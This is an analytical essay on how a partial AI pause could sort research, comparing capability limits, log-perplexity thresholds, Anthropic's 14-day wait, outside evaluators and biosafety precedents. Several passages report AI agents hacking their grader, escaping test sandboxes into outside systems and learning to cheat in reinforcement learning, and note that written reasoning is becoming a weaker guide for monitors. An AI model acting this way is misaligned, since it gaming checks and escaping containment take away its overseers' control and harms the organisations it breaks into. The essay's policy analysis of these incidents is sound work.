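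Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's driving model were both built from general models, so a rule that classified products by their underlying model would treat a robot arm like a chat assistant. A regulator could instead test whether the final version still has its general skills. Heavy training on one job sometimes makes a model forget others, but RT-2's developers deliberately kept web data in the training mix, which would make it harder for a robot like theirs to qualify as narrow.

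### Programming and AI research

Counting tasks works worst for tasks that help people build other systems. A system that only trains models to perform tasks described to it would have a breadth of 1/100 on a list of 100 tasks. Yet with enough data and computing power, its owner could soon have a model for each of the other 99. The AI development services in Drexler's scheme would train models in this way.

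Aguirre regards the point at which AI systems match human researchers at AI research as a critical threshold. After it, he expects fast progress to much more powerful systems and probably a runaway. Part of the effect is already measurable. Reason reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

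Counting every task that a system's products can do would not repair the definition, because it would also classify ordinary software for training neural networks as extremely broad. People have used that software to build systems as different as AlphaFold and ChatGPT. An automated researcher differs from such software in how little people have to contribute, which a list of tasks does not measure.

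Programming is even harder to classify. Most of the code that AI tools write has nothing to do with AI, and stopping those tools would hurt nearly every company that makes software. But the same skills are used to write training code and run experiments. The Sanders bill covers a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A coding assistant that saves a researcher an hour a day probably doesn't greatly accelerate that research. If it wrote all of a laboratory's code while people only chose the experiments, lawyers could dispute whether it had automated the research.

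The AI systems that are best at AI research have so far been general models, so the problem is less urgent than it looks. Research involves reading papers, planning experiments, writing code and interpreting results, and a system that can do all this can usually do many other tasks. The European definition would cover such systems without any special provision.

If a pause banned new general models but allowed new narrow ones, a system specialized in AI research, trained only on code, mathematics and technical papers, would be one of the most valuable narrow systems anyone could build. Its developer could ask to be treated like the maker of a transcription model. To refuse, a regulator would need a list of tasks that no new system may do, however narrow it is.

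Casar seems to be moving towards a list with a single entry. In an interview released on 11 November 2026, he called for a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, and thought it might attract some Republicans. Officials would not have to count tasks under such a law, but its drafters would still have to define recursive self-improvement, a term that appears once, undefined, in the bill he introduced with Sanders.

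## Limits on measured capability

A limit on measured capability stops work when a model reaches a set score on a test, regardless of how many tasks the model can do or how its developers built it. This kind of limit is more direct than a compute limit, which uses the size of a training run as a stand-in for capability. Regulators also wouldn't have to keep lowering it as methods improve, because a developer with a more efficient method would reach it sooner.

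OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has made the most specific proposal. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), he proposed log-perplexity as a metric that companies could share. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, quote his plan for common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Under this plan, companies would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

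### How log-perplexity works

Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that was not in its training data. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to xᵢ, the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40% to the next three tokens in a line of code. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and their average is 1.00. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0.

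OpenAI tests its models after pretraining and before post-training, on a fixed sample from its own codebase. The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
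| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences in score add up over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as much probability as one that scores 0.91.

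### The faster fall in 2026

OpenAI published scores for 13 models, and METR analysed them two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

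The sevenfold figure is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, the speed-up could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted. Nor does the figure show that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. METR found no matching break in its own capability index or in Epoch AI's, both of which summarise how well finished models do on many tests. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long output, which would affect those indexes but not log-perplexity.

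Anthropic's models also seem to have improved faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear. METR warns against comparing the two companies' figures directly, because they come from different test data.

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for OpenAI's curve. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the sudden fall came from catching up, and the new rate may not last.

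### How the score would sort narrow models

A protein or genome model predicts ordinary text and code badly, however large it is. A model that assigned equal probability to 100,000 possible tokens would have a log-perplexity of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, and a genome model could hardly do better, if it could be tested on text at all. A regulator could therefore apply one capability limit to every model, regardless of its purpose. MIRI's compute limit would ban ESM3 and the larger Evo 2, but both would be far from any capability limit that OpenAI's models might reach.

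The test would also help with products built from general models. Inspectors could measure the base model of a robot or a car once, and the manufacturer could then train that model on movements or driving as much as it liked. A company could not avoid the test by training a stronger vision-language model and calling it a robot component.

A system built for AI research and trained only on code, mathematics and technical papers would probably score well on a test made of code. This is an advantage over counting tasks, which would make the system look narrow. But a model built only to help ordinary programmers would also score well, so the limit could wrongly prohibit it. The test would also miss a general system that did not work by predicting text, although today's leading general models all begin as text predictors.

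### Making scores comparable

The score depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose another model treats the last two tokens in the example above as one and gives that token a probability of 10% (25% × 40%). It predicts the line of code equally well, but its average error is 3.00 / 2 = 1.50 instead of 1.00. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, raises this as an objection to any shared limit. Regulators can largely solve this problem by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens.

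Choosing the test data is harder. OpenAI can use its private code to compare its own models, but other companies can't run that test. If OpenAI published the code, it would soon end up in training data. An outside body could keep a secret test set and run it on every company's models, but that body would need a good deal of access, and companies are wary of revealing anything that might help a rival. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

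Companies could also make a score worse on purpose. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its log-perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Inspectors would easily notice that, but might miss a small change in the training recipe that raised the score by 0.02, about a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate.

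### Gains from post-training and longer reasoning

The score measures a model before reinforcement learning teaches it to reason, and letting the model think for longer does not change it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main criticism on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that a limit based on prediction error alone would have serious drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese account of his post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The index is Anthropic's own measure of overall capability.

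| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was more capable. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in prediction error. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

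Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. Among models with the same log-perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured log-perplexity on code or on web text.

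That would still be a substantial slowdown, but this assumes companies would not change their plans. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

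There is still a decent argument for limiting pretraining. In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI checks a model's behaviour mainly by reading its written reasoning. He also observed that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. A limit on pretraining would therefore hold back the gains that are hardest to monitor, and leave more of the gains that come from reasoning people can at least partly read. But the argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because Pachocki says that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour.

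Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple limit on log-perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI down. Pachocki did not propose relying on that limit alone. Kaplan wants to add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. With those additions, regulators would catch models like o3 but lose some of the simplicity that made a single number attractive.

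### Measuring before training

Developers can't measure a model's score until they have trained it, and by then someone could steal its weights. This is less of a problem for log-perplexity than for most tests. Developers can train a series of small models, plot their errors against the compute used, and extend the curve to the planned run. Inspectors could also test the partly trained model every few days and stop the run when it reached the limit.

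It is much harder to predict what a model with a given score will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said after OpenAI published its data that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. OpenAI can now connect a score of 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics, but only because it trained the model and tried it. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 for the next transformative abilities is an informed guess.

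Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, even to a perfect model. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. A regulator who lowered the limit in equal steps could not tell whether each step permitted a small advance or a very large one.

Kaplan's additional measures are closer to what people fear, but they apply to finished models, so limits based on them work better for controlling how a company uses a model than whether it trains one. A test result can also become outdated if the developer later adds more post-training or better software. A waiting period like Anthropic's is partly meant to give a company the time it needs to test a new model before using it.

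### Altman and Brockman's ceiling

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed a ceiling on superintelligence, relative to people, that would rise as safety improves. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they and Ilya Sutskever argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because doing so would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. A rising ceiling is compatible with that view, because it limits how fast superintelligence arrives without forbidding it.

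To enforce such a ceiling, regulators would need a test that compares AI with people. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizon's growth rate is robust but its level is not. If the human times are wrong by as much as individual people differ, a horizon measured at 100 hours could really be anywhere from 43 to 230 hours, which makes a fixed ceiling hard to enforce.

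Equal steps in the ceiling would not mean equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measure stops working beyond human ability, since nobody can time people on tasks they can't do. Go ratings still work far above the human level because programs can play each other, but scientific research has no equivalent contest.

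The result also depends on how regulators combine scores for different skills. AlphaFold is far better than people at predicting protein shapes, so a separate ceiling for each skill could prohibit it. A ceiling on the average score across 100 skills would permit AlphaFold, but it might also permit a general model that was mediocre at most things and dangerously good at hacking. Pachocki himself wrote in September that AI could become very dangerous by exceeding enough human abilities, even if it didn't exceed all of them.

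Somebody must also decide when safety has improved enough to raise the ceiling, and Pachocki's limits depend on a similar decision. Progress in monitoring is harder to quantify than progress in predicting code. If the companies decided this themselves, commercial pressure would push them to raise the ceiling early.

### Research that changes no model's score

Both proposals would allow research on a new method until somebody used it in a model that came close to the limit. Both would have permitted the transformer and PPO in 2017. Researchers today could test a new optimiser on models that score far worse than GPT-3.5 and publish everything they learned. The proposals would allow nearly all narrow science and much safety research to continue, without the monitoring of researchers that MIRI's draft requires.

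But the unused improvements would accumulate. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's worry that laboratories would use the time to find better ways to train models. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for past research, developers could get eight times as much from the same chips after a two-year limit. When the limit rose, they could use the whole gain at once. If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar has already happened there by accident. Training efficiency would probably improve somewhat more slowly under a limit, because developers could not test their ideas in the largest runs.

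A regulator could look for new methods by comparing scores with training compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn this way, to help separate gains due to better methods from gains due to bigger runs. A small model that predicted text much better than others trained with the same compute would point to a new method long before any model reached the limit. But developers would have to report their small experiments, and a method invented for proteins would not show up until somebody tried it on text.

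## Limits on the purpose of the research

A limit on purpose permits or forbids research according to what the researchers are trying to achieve. Unlike a capability limit, it can directly forbid work on better training methods for general models and still let a biologist use the same methods and chips on proteins. But the regulator then has to determine why someone is doing an experiment, which is harder than determining how many chips it uses.

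### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a trial of such a rule. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company may later lengthen the wait.

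Dario Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. The wait is one of five elements he proposes for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. The others are risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on capability that rise only as safety improves.

Amodei chose a waiting period because he sees the use of AI in AI research as covering a broad range of activities. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei points out that companies have for years used models for mundane jobs, such as speeding up calculations on their chips and writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement,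 and thinks that it may soon be possible and that no company should do it. A waiting period leaves the mundane jobs to older models and stops each new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Amodei had another reason besides recursive self-improvement to call for a slowdown in September. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

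He still rejects a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The argument about authoritarian states is weaker against the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, because China would be a party to it.

Anthropic's delay of its next model was also only partial, because smaller-scale pretraining research continued. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the work of finding them.

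### How much time a wait buys

During a wait, capability research goes on with older models. Let v₁ be its speed with those models and v₂ its speed with the new one. A wait of W days then delays the research by

delay = W × (1 − v₁ / v₂)

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough upper bound on how far the rule would set Anthropic back today. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic now improves its models at twice the earlier rate, and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, it would improve them at 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. Losing all AI help for 14 days would then set Anthropic back 14 × (1 − 1.2/2), or 5.6 days, and losing it for 90 days would set it back 36 days. The actual rule would cause a shorter delay, because researchers keep the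 older models. METR is also very unsure of the doubling, and would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

If AI did nearly all the research, and a new model worked five times as fast as its predecessor, the same waits would delay progress by 11 and 72 days. So the rule has little effect while people do most of the work, but its effect grows as research becomes automated. That suits Amodei's aim of preventing full recursive self-improvement, but it does little to slow progress before then.

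Häggström makes a similar calculation. He assumes that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its models after six more generations, and that nothing happens during each wait. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, which he finds pitiful. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for the proposed law, but he objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

Part of Amodei's answer, as Parekh relays it, is that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so even the six-week delay in pretraining is a lot to give up. Anthropic could presumably lose most of its lead by waiting 90 days if nobody else did. That explains the difference between 14 days and 90, but it also means that the trial cannot show how a company would behave when waiting would seriously harm its competitive position.

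### Aim and effect

The wording of Anthropic's trial differs from that of the proposed law in ways that matter for a partial pause:

| | Anthropic's trial | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models that must wait | Those that advance the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| What they may not do | Research aimed at improving future AI models | Enhance the capabilities of future frontier models |
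| Who can lengthen the wait | Anthropic | A qualified agency |

The trial's literal terms forbid using a new Claude model to improve a protein model, because a protein model is also an AI model. Anthropic probably did not intend this. The proposed law avoids the problem because it specifically refers to frontier models, so a new general model could work on narrow systems from the first day. Supporters of a partial pause want roughly this, though a better optimiser developed for the protein model could later help train the next Claude.

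The trial also depends on the aim of the research, while the proposed law could depend on its effect. Suppose an alignment team uses a new model to find badly designed exercises in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. The trial permits this work because the team wants to stop models from learning to cheat. But if the corrected exercises also teach the next model to program better, the new model has arguably enhanced a frontier model's capabilities, and the law might forbid the work. A law based only on effects would stop a lot of safety research, while one based only on aims would permit any work with a sincere safety purpose, whatever its side effects.

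Those side effects can be large. Learning from human preferences began partly as safety work and made language models far more useful. In a more recent example, described by the economics blog Noahpinion, Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time, between five and seven days. The blog cites this as evidence about how soon AI could automate AI research in general.

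A new model could start on such a project the day after training, because the project addresses an AI safety problem. The work would fit easily into the 14 days. By then, Anthropic would have a safety result, as well as tested software for running the model as a researcher and a good idea of which tasks it does well. The capability teams could use all of this from the fifteenth day.

Anthropic's capability teams might not even have to wait that long to use the findings of exempt projects, because the trial restricts what the new model does and Anthropic has announced no restriction on who may read the results. The company could keep the findings from those teams until the wait was over, but this would conflict with its strategy of publishing safety techniques for others to adopt. It would also be awkward now that Anthropic is moving several of its most senior capability leads to safety and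 security, because they would have to disregard what they had learned there if they ever moved back.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how far progress in safety is just progress in capability in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability tests and combined them into one number per model, the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, and it captured about three quarters of it. They then calculated

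capabilities correlation = correlation(capability number, safety score)

across the models for each of many safety tests. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always do better on the test, so a laboratory could report progress on safety after simply training a larger model. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing.

The results varied widely. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and on a test of moral judgement rose closely with capability. Scores on a test of whether models pursue their goals unethically in text adventure games did not. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe. Of two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one correlated almost perfectly with capability and the other hardly at all.

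A regulator could use this to narrow the safety exemption. A company that wanted to use a new model early would have to name a measure of safety that does not simply rise with capability, and explain how the project would improve it. That would exclude much ordinary model improvement that a company might describe as safety work.

However, it would not deal with the overlap that matters most for a purpose rule. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, not research projects, and two scores can rise together even if work on one does not improve the other. A project can also improve a measure unrelated to capability and still produce a method that is relevant to it. The Noahpinion example shows another kind of overlap, in which the research tools are useful for both purposes even if the safety result is not.

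How much the research allowed during a wait helps capability also depends on how a company responds to the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of a new model's research use would normally go to capability and 30% to safety, and that a fifth of the safety work also helps capability. Then 76% of normal use helps capability. During a wait, when only the safety work continues, this falls to 6% of normal use. But if the company expands its safety work to 60% of normal use and chooses projects so that half of that work helps capability, the figure rises to 30%, even though every project still has a defensible safety purpose.

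### Embedded evaluators

Under Anthropic's trial, the company decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims at capability. As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that governments place in some banks.

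Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. METR had already sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic between August and late October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI.

The same kinds of data would help evaluators check purpose. They could start with the records of which teams used a new model during the wait. A request to write code for the next pretraining run would be an obvious breach. For less obvious cases, evaluators could read a random sample of the supposedly exempt jobs. If 2% of those jobs were capability work, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them 87% of the time. But if a company hid five important experiments among 10,000 jobs, a sample of that size would include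 one only about 5% of the time.

Evaluators could also work backwards, as Project Hindsight did with weapons, by listing the changes to the next model's training recipe and tracing each one to its source. This would show which research had contributed to the model, regardless of the purpose stated for that research. But tracing identifies a breach only after the new method is in use, and the company cannot unlearn it.

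In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators would be independent enough for this role. He writes that supervisors work in banks because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay them equally well, they are hardly outsiders. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

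Anthropic and METR have partial answers. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially, and METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models. Amodei's second essay, published after Karpf's article, proposes making evaluators compulsory and giving government or licensed testers the power to block training. That would answer the objection about legal force, but not the one about salaries.

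METR's work so far gives reasons both for and against relying on outside evaluators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Publishing that second finding suggests that METR was not just trying to please the company. However, Anthropic's redactions limit what outsiders can check in METR's main assessment. According to METR, the company redacted the information because it could accelerate other AI developers. This is a sensible reason during a slowdown, but it leaves the public having to take METR's word for the conclusions. A purpose rule would regularly create this problem, since the details that show whether an experiment improves capability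 are often the ones a competitor would want.

### The European exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes research by its purpose, but it does so to exempt research, whereas a pause would restrict it. The Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It separately excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

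The word "solely" makes the scientific exclusion fairly strict. A university's genome model could qualify, but a company that planned to sell the same model probably could not claim the exclusion. Commercial laboratories therefore rely mainly on the exclusion for work before release, which depends more on a project's stage than on anyone's motives.

A series of accidents in 2026 put that exclusion in doubt. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and into Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, and Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered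 were insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing.

The European Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties of providers of advanced models apply from the start of the large pretraining run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, sees no clear consensus. He describes the EU AI Act as product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market, and a model that escapes during a test may never have been placed on the market.

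The exception for real-world testing does not settle the matter either. The agents acted in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer plans in order to gather data, and these developers believed their tests were contained. The Commission has the better argument on policy, because a duty to assess the risk of losing control would be of little use if it began only after release, but the lawyers' reading may be closer to the text. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings may open in December or January, so an answer could come soon.

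These accidents are also a reason for caution about exempting safety work. Companies run cybersecurity tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so Anthropic's 14-day rule would presumably permit them from the first day. Yet such tests led to some of the year's most serious incidents. Research with a good purpose may be worth its risks, but a regulator can learn little about the size of those risks from the purpose. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems. Regulators could apply this condition to every experiment with a new model, whatever the experiment's purpose.

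Liability is another way to avoid judging motives in advance. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees and also supports letting states pass stricter laws than the federal government. But he considers the safety standard that Anthropic holds up to its competitors woefully inadequate, and he thinks liability is not enough on its own because companies' incentives differ from the public's.

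Intentions can matter in court as well. Gori notes that under EU product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If an AI agent escaped, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the developer never wanted the escape, or whether the developer must also show what it did to prevent one.

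## How other sciences have sorted permitted from forbidden research

Governments and scientists in other fields have sorted research with rules much like those proposed for AI. US officials judged virus experiments by their expected results, molecular biologists sorted recombinant DNA experiments by type, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their purpose.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

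Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. It became controversial around 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. In January 2012, flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House announced its own pause.

The U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. Researchers could still study natural viruses, unless their tests were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

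Each funding agency applied the rule to the experiments it paid for and decided any unclear cases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects and asked the scientists in charge whether the pause applied. According to a Q&A from the U.S. Government (2014), officials stopped affected work done under contracts but could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

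Problems appeared within a week. KBIA's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, had to stop developing a mouse model of MERS during an outbreak. To test drugs on mice, she first needed a form of the virus that made them sicker, and the rule covered creating one. Another researcher's stop order included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. That order was probably a mistake, since officials wrote the following month that surveillance should generally continue. The MERS project, however, clearly met the rule's definition.

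The U.S. pause on funding high-risk virus research had stopped 21 projects by the time it ended, and 10 of them had received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. An exemption did not mean that a project was harmless, so we can't assume that all 10 were stopped by mistake. But because nearly half of the projects needed exemptions, the rule by itself did little to separate permitted research from forbidden research.

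The pause may also have wrongly permitted some work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes an NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus. Some critics think the pause should have covered the study. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change did not make it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the study fell outside the pause's definition.

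### Review and prohibition since 2017

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Agencies had to refer a project to a health department panel if they could reasonably anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The panel applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method.

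The second of these criteria has a weakness, which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. If the question is whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, he notes, only the dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty. A researcher can therefore meet the criterion by asking a narrow enough question. An AI company seeking a safety exemption could do the same by asking something that only its newest model can answer.

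The panel reviewed only four projects before 2025. *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, says the panel approved two that the 2014 pause had interrupted and found the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two unacceptable as proposed. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), from GAO, which audits for Congress, says instead that the panel found the third project acceptable with extra precautions. It adds that NIH funded the project only after the researchers switched to other methods, and in both accounts the enhanced-pathogen work did not go ahead.

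GAO's auditors could not tell whether four projects were too few. The panel saw only the projects that agencies referred, and nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told them that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". The NIH institute that referred all the projects had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer doubtful cases.

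A replacement policy from 2024 was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered a new one and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until it was ready. The suspension was much broader than the 2014 pause, which covered three viruses. Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 suspended awards for tuberculosis research alone, more than all the projects paused in 2014. NIH flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology protested that some of the suspended research was essential to public health.

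NIH staff had identified the projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. A senior official told them that this was inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list. The people who knew the projects best could therefore no longer correct an overbroad rule, at least during the suspension.

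The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in final form in July 2026, bans federal funding for work that aims at, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include resistance to useful drugs and the ability to infect new hosts. An independent body must review projects that might fall under the ban. The policy defines "potential" to mean that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

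This definition is better than the 2014 one, though people can still disagree about what is trivial. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work is covered. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year, and an institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years if one is false. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

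### Expected results in AI research

The research ban in MIRI's draft agreement works in much the same way, because officials would have to decide whether a project is likely to advance superintelligence. The virologists had an easier task in 2014, because they had to consider three kinds of virus and two dangerous properties, and an experiment on ferrets could show fairly quickly whether a virus had acquired those properties. By contrast, a reviewer of the PPO algorithm in 2017 would have had to foresee chat assistants that appeared five years later.

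Both the 2014 and 2026 rules also leave out most purely computational work. This is reasonable in biology, because a virus that exists only on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody with a laboratory makes it. In AI, the computational work is the product, and anyone can easily copy it once it leaks.

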